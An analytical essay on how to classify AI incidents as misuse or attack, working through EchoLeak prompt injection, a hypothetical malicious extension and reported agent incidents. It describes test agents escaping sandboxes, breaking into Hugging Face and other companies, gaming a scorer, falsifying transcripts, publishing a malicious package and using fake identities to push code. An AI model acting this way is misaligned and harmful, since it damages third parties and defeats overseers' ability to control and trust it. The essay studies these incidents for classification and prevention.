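The line between misuse and attack was already unclear for chatbots. Hoffmann's examples of misuse include criminals who used ChatGPT to create malware and state-sponsored hackers from four countries who used it for phishing (sending deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other access). The examples of attacks include hackers who tried dozens of prompting strategies to make GPT-4 and Claude write phishing e-mails and malware. Both groups had the same aims and produced largely the same things. The second group appears under attacks because safeguards come up in the account of what it did.

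An older example resembles EchoLeak. Antisemitic groups posted pictures of portable ovens labeled "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search showed them to people who typed in that phrase. The groups planted text where a system would process it, and the system passed the result on to an innocent user. Hoffmann counts this as misuse, even though the culprits weren't the people using the search, because the groups exploited the way the search normally works.

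The two definitions overlap because misuse depends on a user or operator intending harm, while attack depends on someone compromising or manipulating the system. A user who manipulates a system to cause harm meets both definitions, which fits Hoffmann's remark that attacks often enable misuse.

Security specialists avoid the problem by making attack the broader term. NIST, the US standards agency, lists misuse among the attacks on generative AI. According to the OECD's summary of the 2025 edition, NIST's scheme also covers "direct and indirect prompt injection". In direct injection, the person typing supplies the manipulative text, while in indirect injection the text is hidden in something the system reads. In this wide sense, "prompt injection" describes a technique and doesn't indicate whether the user was the culprit or the victim. Limiting the term to planted text is more useful for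 sorting incidents because it at least rules out the user's own requests.

### From planted text to an action

Planted text works because a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The model receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give some passages priority or mark others as untrusted, which lowers the risk but does not create a firm boundary.

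David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The damage is a wrong recommendation, as in many of the older incidents, and a recruiter who reads the CV can still reject it.

An agent with tools can act on the sentence itself, so the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Security engineers call a program with extensive privileges a confused deputy when it carries out a request for someone who has fewer. The sender of the EchoLeak e-mail could not open the employee's files, but Copilot could, because it worked with the employee's access. Willison (2025), a software developer, regarded EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Each of those products combined access to private data, exposure to malicious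 text and a way of sending data out.

The ability to act changes more in EchoLeak than in the espionage case. It let the spies work faster and with fewer people, but Claude was still doing what its users wanted. In EchoLeak, it let the system carry out the wishes of someone other than its user. The older scheme mostly assumed that a system would carry out its user's wishes, or that a human would come between the output and the harm.

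After such an attack, a log of file access would show an assistant opening documents that the employee was entitled to see. Unless the company had also kept the text Copilot read, an investigator might conclude that the model had leaked the data by mistake and call the case an AI failure. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. A coder needs the same records to tell an attack from an AI failure.

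### Asking whose authority the instruction carried

One possible fix is for the coder to find the instruction that led to the harmful action and ask whether it came from a principal. If it did, and the principal intended harm, the case is misuse. If an outsider wrote the instruction and the agent treated it as a principal's, the case is an attack.

Under this test, the espionage campaign is misuse. The operators controlled the accounts, set the tasks and approved the important steps. Most of the sub-agents' immediate instructions came from software, but those instructions trace back to people. EchoLeak is an attack because the sender of an e-mail has no right to give orders to the recipient's assistant.

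The test works only if authority means a person's position in relation to the agent, not permission for the particular request. Anthropic could object that it never authorised espionage, so the group's instructions carried no legitimate authority either. But by that standard no case would count as misuse, since all misuse goes against the developer's intentions. Authority must also mean authority over the agent, not over the systems it reaches. The spies had no rights in their victims' networks, but intruders lack such rights whatever tool they use.

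Deception still matters, because it shows that a safeguard was present and failed. A coder can record it separately, which produces four combinations instead of two overlapping categories:

| | No manipulation of the model | Manipulation of the model |
|---|---|---|
| **A principal gave the harmful instruction** | 4chan users imitate celebrities with a voice model | The espionage group lies to Claude about its purpose |
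| **An outsider gave it** | An intruder uses a stolen key, and the model complies | A hidden instruction in an e-mail redirects Copilot |

The rows and columns point to different preventive measures. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic banned accounts and improved its detection of malicious use. Banning the user would have made no sense in EchoLeak, so Microsoft changed its product. The manipulation column concerns the safeguards that somebody got around. In the espionage campaign, this was Claude's training to refuse harmful work, and in EchoLeak it was Microsoft's filter for injected instructions.

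Attacks made with stolen keys are hard to classify. Anthropic's 2026 account describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, who stole keys to AI services during their intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key look to the AI service like the paying customer's. Under the authority test, this is an attack because the thieves are outsiders, but they planted no text and may not have deceived the model. Anthropic includes the case in a report on misuse, which makes sense from its point of view because the thieves used the service much as a malicious customer would.

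A coder could settle this by asking how the instruction reached the agent. The thief's requests came through the channel for principals, while the EchoLeak instruction came in material that Copilot was supposed to treat as information. Calling the first case misuse with stolen access and the second an attack by prompt injection describes what happened better than one label for both. Separate labels also help distinguish the remedies, because the victim of the theft has to protect and replace its keys, which would do nothing against a malicious e-mail.

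The test applies only when there is a harmful instruction. It does not cover the case in which OpenAI's test models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because nobody had ordered the attack.

### A worked example: the invoice extension

Extensions are a harder case than e-mails, because the user deliberately gives them some influence over the agent. Suppose a bookkeeper uses an agent that can read her company's invoices and send e-mail. She installs a third-party extension advertised as a way to put invoices into a standard format. Its instructions for the agent describe the formatting, but they also contain a hidden instruction to send a copy of each invoice to an outside address. The agent formats the invoices and sends the copies.

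In the decision tree, the extension's author intends harm. The author is a developer, which suggests harm by design, but the author designed the extension, not the agent. To the agent, the author is an outsider who manipulates it, which suggests an attack. The bookkeeper is the user and did not intend harm, so it is not misuse.

The authority test in its simplest form is hard to apply here because the bookkeeper, when she installed the extension, told the agent to follow its instructions, and those included the hidden passage. Unlike the EchoLeak sender, the extension's author had some authority, but only what she had granted for a particular purpose. The coder therefore has to ask what she agreed to. She agreed to formatting but not to sending copies elsewhere, so the case is an attack. Harm by design can be a second label for the extension.

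Small changes to the facts change the answer. If the bookkeeper knew about the hidden passage and installed the extension to steal from her employer, the case is misuse because she is a user who intends harm, even though the employer is also one of the agent's principals. If an honest author wrote the extension and a criminal tampered with an update, the case is still an attack, but the author is a victim and the distribution channel needs protection.

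The most difficult version has no hidden passage. A long list of permissions on the installation page includes sending copies of invoices to the extension's maker "for quality purposes", and the bookkeeper clicks "accept" without reading it. If the maker then sells the data, it can say that she consented. Data protection lawyers have argued for years about whether such consent is real, and two careful coders could easily disagree. Under the authority test, the dispute is about the wording on an installation page, which outsiders can read, rather than the author's intent, which they can rarely establish.

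Kumar and colleagues have separate categories for misuse, indirect prompt injection and malicious components, and the original version of the example fits the last two. Their rules for applying the agent-risk list from OWASP, a software security organisation, would also allow more than one code. Several labels are reasonable here because they describe different facts, that the extension was hostile and that it worked by giving the agent instructions.

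For prevention, David C cites a simple rule from an online discussion involving Willison. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's e-mail would then have no access to internal files. Applied strictly, the rule would also prevent much of what people want from an assistant, such as answering a customer's e-mail with information from the company's records. It is easier to apply to the invoice extension, which needs to read and rewrite invoices but not to send e-mail. If the agent could not send anything while following the extension's instructions, the copies would not leave the company.

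## OpenAI's test models break into Hugging Face: an attack nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company, so there is no human instruction to which the authority test can be applied.

### The test and the models

According to Willison, a paper dated 11 May 2026 describes ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to exploit it and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in.

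OpenAI says in its technical report that it wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. It also left out the products' system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and automatic review of risky actions. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments with no direct internet access.

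Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and collaborate with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also publicly available, though not in this configuration. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model". The technical report instead describes a prototype, about the same scale as Sol, that OpenAI never planned to release.

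### Two investigations of one break-in

For several days, each company was investigating half of the same event. Their reports give this sequence:

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to agents working on ExploitGym and let the test continue | |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server, and shut it down | |
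| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet and find exposed Hugging Face credentials | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents move through production systems until the company shuts them out |
| 16 July | | The company announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | |
| 19 July | A new alert about internal activity leads back to ExploitGym | |
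| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The company confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

The agents got past their isolation, then used the exposed credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software to enter its production systems. By OpenAI's account, they ran code on 41 servers that process datasets, gained administrator access to a connected group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for cloud accounts and for Hugging Face's private network and internal messaging.

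Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that most failed. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

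The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. According to The Decoder, they compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and so blocked the requests. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

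OpenAI made the connection almost by chance. It had contacted Hugging Face so that the company could disable the stolen credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, which revealed that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning text the models wrote before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They published their findings on 26 August.

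Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found one another through a server from which they all fetched software. They turned it into a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The break-in is therefore the same event as the much-discussed case of 1,200 separate agents organising themselves. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on Sol.

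The most important board began on 8 July, when an agent with an apparently unsolvable task posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. They divided up work, named owners for shared projects and introduced holds and vetoes to avoid overwriting each other's changes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

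One agent with a large remaining budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The researchers sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. These were sub-agents in the ordinary sense, but no person had put one in charge of the others.

The agents had worked out early how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of their joint projects were attempts to get around this check. OpenAI had never turned such a check on, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

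Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found a somewhat different motive. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer or its source code, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. About 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records. These counts come from an AI system's classifications, which the researchers did not check closely, so the ranking of motives is more credible than the exact figures.

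Their report also has broader limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions in advance, and could remove non-public information, though the researchers say every redaction important to their conclusions is marked. They also had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found no case of it lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

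### The label Hugging Face would have chosen

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had broken in but did not know who was behind it. In its disclosure, the company considered two possibilities, a jailbroken commercial model and an unrestricted open-weight model, and in both cases it assumed that a person had planned the attack.

A coder who had only this document would have answered yes to the question about intent. The coder would then have had to choose between misuse and harm by design, which Hoffmann often could not do either. Five days later, it became clear that neither answer was right. On 16 July, two coders could have agreed perfectly and both been wrong, because OpenAI had not yet found the deciding fact in its own files.

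Hoffmann's attack category covers attacks on AI systems, so the Hugging Face break-in does not fit it, even though "attack" is the natural word for what happened. The AI agents were the attackers, and they broke into servers that process data. Those servers do not count as an AI system just because Hugging Face is an AI company.

The events on the message board were closer to Hoffmann's category. Newly arrived agents read messages from strangers and acted on them, much as Copilot acted on the e-mail in EchoLeak. The messages drew many agents into an attack unrelated to their instructions. But other agents had written the messages, with no outsider behind them, so the chain of instructions leads back only to OpenAI's request for a benchmark score.

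### The labels available to OpenAI

OpenAI's staff were both the developers and the users. They did ask the models to hack, but the targets were programs supplied for that purpose. Misuse would require that the staff intended to harm someone, and neither company suggests in its report that they did.

That leaves the three unintentional mechanisms, and each of them fits a different part of the event.

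The category "AI failure" fits the agents' decision to leave their task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that only the specified vulnerability counted. But the label suggests a system that works badly, and the agents that entered Hugging Face were hacking extremely well. More skilful agents might have got further, so their case differs from that of the Arkansas algorithm, which a better calculation would have fixed.

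Failure of human oversight fits the weeks before the break-in better than it fitted any of the database deletions. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, people investigated an alert, found that agents were using an internal server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. They saw the behaviour and did not correct it, which is what the label describes. But the label does not explain why hundreds of agents behaved this way, and it fits the days of the attack less well, because no alert led OpenAI's responders to stop the agents between the restart on 7 July and 19 July.

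Integration harm fits the combination of model and test. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep going, and then gave it tasks that may have had no solution. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Persistence, which is useful on hard problems, becomes harmful when a problem is impossible and the model has a way out of the test environment. However, integration harm assumes a system that works as intended, and OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the developer wanted.

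A coder could assign all three labels. Unlike in the PocketOS case, the labels would identify separate events with separate remedies, so multi-label coding works fairly well here. But it doesn't record how the events are connected. The unsolvable tasks made cheating more likely, the training made it persistent, and the decision to continue in June gave agents time to develop the habit further.

### Containment, misalignment or a reckless test

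Commentators have mostly looked for a single explanation, and for security specialists the obvious one is poor containment. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the operator's speed and autonomy as new but its methods as familiar, and recommends standard precautions such as isolating code and limiting what each credential can do. OpenAI has made similar repairs. It has restricted network access from its research systems and added independent layers of isolation in case any one of them fails.

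Containment would have worked whatever the agents were trying to do. But a weak barrier only explains how the agents could leave, not why they tried, and Amazon's argument about Kiro has the same gap. The cases differ in that Kiro reportedly used permissions it already had, while these agents worked for days to get access that OpenAI had withheld.

A second explanation is that the models pursued their goal in a misaligned way. OpenAI describes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended route to a high score. OpenAI also found reward hacking in the model's training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more frequent over at least one of the research model's training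 runs.

"Pursuit of the assigned goal" best explains why the agents left their task, but it does not describe everything they did. Some agents took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results would help the other agents. One received permission for such an experiment on condition that it accept "permadeath". An agent concerned only with its own score would have had little reason to agree, unless it had already given up on that score, as some had. OpenAI suspects that the agents' training in collaboration carried over to a setting where nobody wanted them to collaborate.

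Bruce Schneier, a security writer, holds OpenAI responsible. On his blog, he asks why nobody is prosecuting the company under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, a self-spreading program from 1988 that was also "an experiment that escaped the lab". One reader replied that prosecutors had been able to prove intent in the Morris case, and that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, similarly says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence requires a person to hack knowingly.

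Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known risk, so whether OpenAI was reckless depends largely on what it knew when it restarted the tests on 7 July. It knew that agents had taken over an internal server. It had also replaced the server, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the manufacturer, which suggests it was not indifferent to the risk. Responders had described the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the people in charge of incident response had not understood its importance. This looks more like an ordinary failure to pass information upwards than recklessness, but the evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

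The design of the test is a separate matter from the decision to restart it. OpenAI did not mean to set impossible tasks, and it can be hard to tell whether a vulnerability is exploitable. Testing without safeguards also has a legitimate purpose, since testing only a restricted model reveals little about what someone could do after removing the restrictions. Anthropic has had similar incidents in its own tests. But a test without other safeguards depends heavily on isolation, and OpenAI had evidence from May onwards that agents were getting around the isolation.

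The three explanations could all be true, and each points to a different group at OpenAI: the people who run the infrastructure, those who train the models and those who decide whether a test continues. Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses in its own software but had no influence over any of those groups.

### Intent when no person intended the harm

Since no person intended harm, the break-in falls on the same branch of the decision tree as a miscalculated benefit or a badly planned shift. That seems wrong to many people because the agents' actions were not accidental. They searched for credentials, tried one method after another and moved deeper into the network whenever one worked.

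A coder could classify an action as goal-directed without making any claim about what the model feels or whether it has a mind. The action would qualify if the record shows that the agent chose it as a step towards some result and changed its methods when they failed. The coder could separately check whether the agent had information that the action was outside its task. Investigators can examine all of this in the agent's behaviour and text.

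The evidence on each point is unusually good. Hundreds of agents switched to Hugging Face after one showed that it could read files there, and they kept replacing methods that failed. Their reasoning also shows that they had the information to recognize the attack as unauthorized. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the exploit was out of scope but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

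This contradicts an early interpretation by Fortune, which wrote in July that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. The article also quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may still be right, since the agents showed little interest in damaging Hugging Face. One avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials.

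Constraints sometimes changed what the agents did. One declined to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another proposed e-mailing the owner of a private dataset, asked the board for consent and dropped the idea after a third agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). These were exceptions. In all the transcripts, the researchers found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried to.

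A model's written reasoning may not reliably reflect the computation behind its actions. This was a serious problem in the Replit case, where the agent confessed afterwards, in reply to a leading question. Here the reasoning came before the actions and usually matched them, in many separate transcripts. It may still have left out something important, but someone coding the incident only needs to know that the information about scope was present and did not stop the agent.

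The transcripts are a more serious problem. Because the agents expected a scorer to read them, they developed ways to make a transcript show a different action from the one they had taken. At least 96 transcripts contain these false entries. All the examples the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but a more ambitious falsification would also have been harder to find. The criterion that the record must contain the deciding facts was written to deal with missing or private records, without considering that the system under investigation might have altered them.

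Intending an action is also different from intending the harm it does. The agents broke in to get information about the scorer. Hoffmann's rule for unclear cases would keep the break-in classified as unintentional, but it would also hide that the agents had repeatedly noted that they were outside their task.

Moving the case to the intentional side would create a different problem. The labels there exist to identify a person whose behaviour someone can deter, punish or block, and a model is not such a person. The company that trained it might also welcome a label that made the agent the culprit. It seems better to reserve the first question for people and to divide AI failure according to what the agent had to go on:

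- In a mistaken action, the agent lacks or misreads a relevant fact. The PocketOS agent guessed that a deletion would affect only the test environment.
- In a knowing departure, the record shows that the agent had the relevant limit before it and acted against it in pursuit of some result. "Knowing" refers only to information in the record.

The distinction affects prevention. Requiring an agent to check first may help if it tends to guess wrongly. Telling the agents in ExploitGym again that Hugging Face was out of scope would probably have helped less, since many of them had already written that it was. OpenAI's plan includes changing what it rewards and penalising this kind of behaviour during training.

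The two types can still occur together. Some agents guessed, without evidence, that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the programs they were supposed to attack. They were wrong about what they would find, but they had also noted that they had no permission to look. A coder would also have to decide whether to classify the event as a whole or each of the 700 agents separately, since about a quarter of the agents in the sample of 100 had joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them to.

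### Whether capability mattered

Hoffmann found that harm in the older incidents correlated only weakly with a system's capability. The Arkansas algorithm and the Starbucks scheduler were simple programs that affected many people because institutions relied on them.

The Hugging Face break-in looks like a counterexample. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with stolen credentials across several companies' systems, which a weaker model could not have done. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

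But a capability can be necessary for an incident without predicting how much harm results. This incident did less known harm to people than the loss of home care in Arkansas. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and the agents read private data, but the company reported no lasting damage to its public services. A single case could not overturn a correlation, but this one does reveal a limit of the older sample. Few if any of its systems could carry out an intrusion like this by themselves, so the sample could not show what happens once such systems are common.

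OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the circumstances also mattered a great deal. OpenAI measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. Because the comparison changes the model's setting rather than its skill, it supports Hoffmann's view that capability alone is a poor guide to harm. However, the experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test setups.

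A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring at this scale. If it applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would remain. Seven agents might never have found one another or built the shared tools that the larger group used, so the effect could be much greater than a hundredfold. But a single agent discovered how to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the others followed.

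## Anthropic's test incidents: one set of events, two explanations

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for cases where models had reached the internet. It found three incidents by 24 July 2026 and a fourth in August. By September it had changed its explanation of the incidents, so a coder using the July account would have chosen a different label from one using the later account.

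### Four break-ins during tests

All four incidents happened in exercises that Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, had built for Anthropic. In each one, Anthropic asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag, and told it that it had no internet access. In fact a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three cases, and its September assessment adds the last:

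- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag, but it found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked that company. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 read that staff at the fictional company would install a Python package that did not yet exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.
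- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours, as someone had configured it to do. The model scanned about 9,000 others, broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it recognised the company as real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

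### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic argued that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation, because it had told them they were offline. But it criticised Mythos 5 for the lengths it went to, including looking for money to pay for a phone number to register an e-mail address.

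Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. On 9 September, Anthropic named those faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of Claude's own statements.

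Anthropic reached the new explanation mainly by reading the models' actions and written reasoning more thoroughly. It also questioned the models at various points in the transcripts, examined their internal activations and used resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a point in the transcript, change its context and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic is less certain of the resampling results than of the models' reasoning and answers. But resampling lets a developer with the model and a transcript test, at least approximately, what would have happened otherwise, which people classifying older incidents could only guess.

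For Mythos 5, the results contradict much of the July account. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the run one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion about 1% of the time. In replays from just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, stronger signs of a real environment made it more likely to say the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. But it still acted outside the sandbox in roughly 45% of replays, about the same rate as without those signs.

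A false belief still played some part. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 did not upload the package by the original route in any replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. This suggests that Mythos 5 would give up the belief, but only if given proof that few real situations provide.

The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 worst, because the model was mistaken about whether it had permission, not about whether the company was real. When Anthropic asked it at various points during the attack, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that the model itself had authorisation. A record showing a long-established business barely changed its behaviour, while a firm note from the operator prohibiting access stopped it completely.

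In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. Later replays from the same point weakened that evidence, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. But when Anthropic gave it an explicit way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always abandoned the task within four turns of losing its target.

Anthropic added a cause but still calls the configuration error the proximate one, and it believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a sealed environment. In Hoffmann's terms, the July account suggests integration harm or a failure of oversight, and the September account adds AI failure.

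Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task. It had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. The company now calls leaving them out a mistake, and a version trained on more of them later showed less biased reasoning. Anthropic found no single root cause for the incidents, but a better-sealed test environment would not have corrected this decision.

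Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the registry was simulated. This is probably best described as a mistaken action that the agent's own reasoning sustained. It does not exactly match either kind of AI failure in the Hugging Face case, simply lacking a fact or knowingly breaking a rule, because the model had the evidence in front of it and nobody had given it a rule. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone. Readings of the model's internal activations hint at unspoken doubts, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive on their own.

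The September account is more credible than the July one partly because it is less flattering to Anthropic, which wrote it. Anthropic's finding that its newer models behave better is flattering to the company, so it lacks this reason for credibility. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour on a real network could be better or worse.

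### A British test with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places the Mythos 5 actions in nine of that model's 43 runs.

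In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to open-source software. It then researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, this would probably count as a near harm because a person outside the system prevented the damage.

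Anthropic's July explanation doesn't fit this case, because the open connection was intentional. AISI's mistake was an error in the prompt that, in some runs, led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. Near-impossible tasks may have made transgressions more likely, as they did in OpenAI's test. But AISI reports that the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly, so the main label is AI failure.

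AISI later studied the model's behaviour in simulated copies of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

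This supports Anthropic's September account and comes from an organisation that does not sell the model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two still disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that someone is evaluating them. The answer affects what the AI failure label implies, since a model that behaves better only because it recognises an evaluation might still have the fault, which would be harder to find.

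In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, so AISI does not treat the model's faults as an excuse for weak containment.

### A false murder tip and twenty visa applications

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases from its tests and internal use, some of which involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates these cases as much less severe than the break-ins and calls their real-world impact "minimal".

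One of the agencies was the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had assigned the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the website did not describe a suspect.

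According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic said the model's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never passed on for investigation. They were angrier about the delay. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the form. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the company for taking two months to report it. The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police, and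 only the first is a failure to supervise the model.

Agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that agents filed one in May and 19 in August, and that the department had processed none of them when the problem was discovered. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) attributes the filings to practice environments that failed to load. A White House task force responded by demanding that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents, and called this "not optional".

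The August applications came after Anthropic had found the first break-ins. Anthropic said on 31 August that its security work earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts after the evaluations had run.

### Broken instructions and missing ones

Most of these agents had no instruction that covered what they did, though people often describe such cases as agents disobeying their instructions. In the July cases, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. This described their environment, and once it turned out to be false, the models had to work out whether it implied a prohibition. The prompts also didn't limit which systems the models could attack.

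Under Anthropic's August rules, outside testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network. Testers must also state which targets and actions are in scope and confirm that the model can solve the task.

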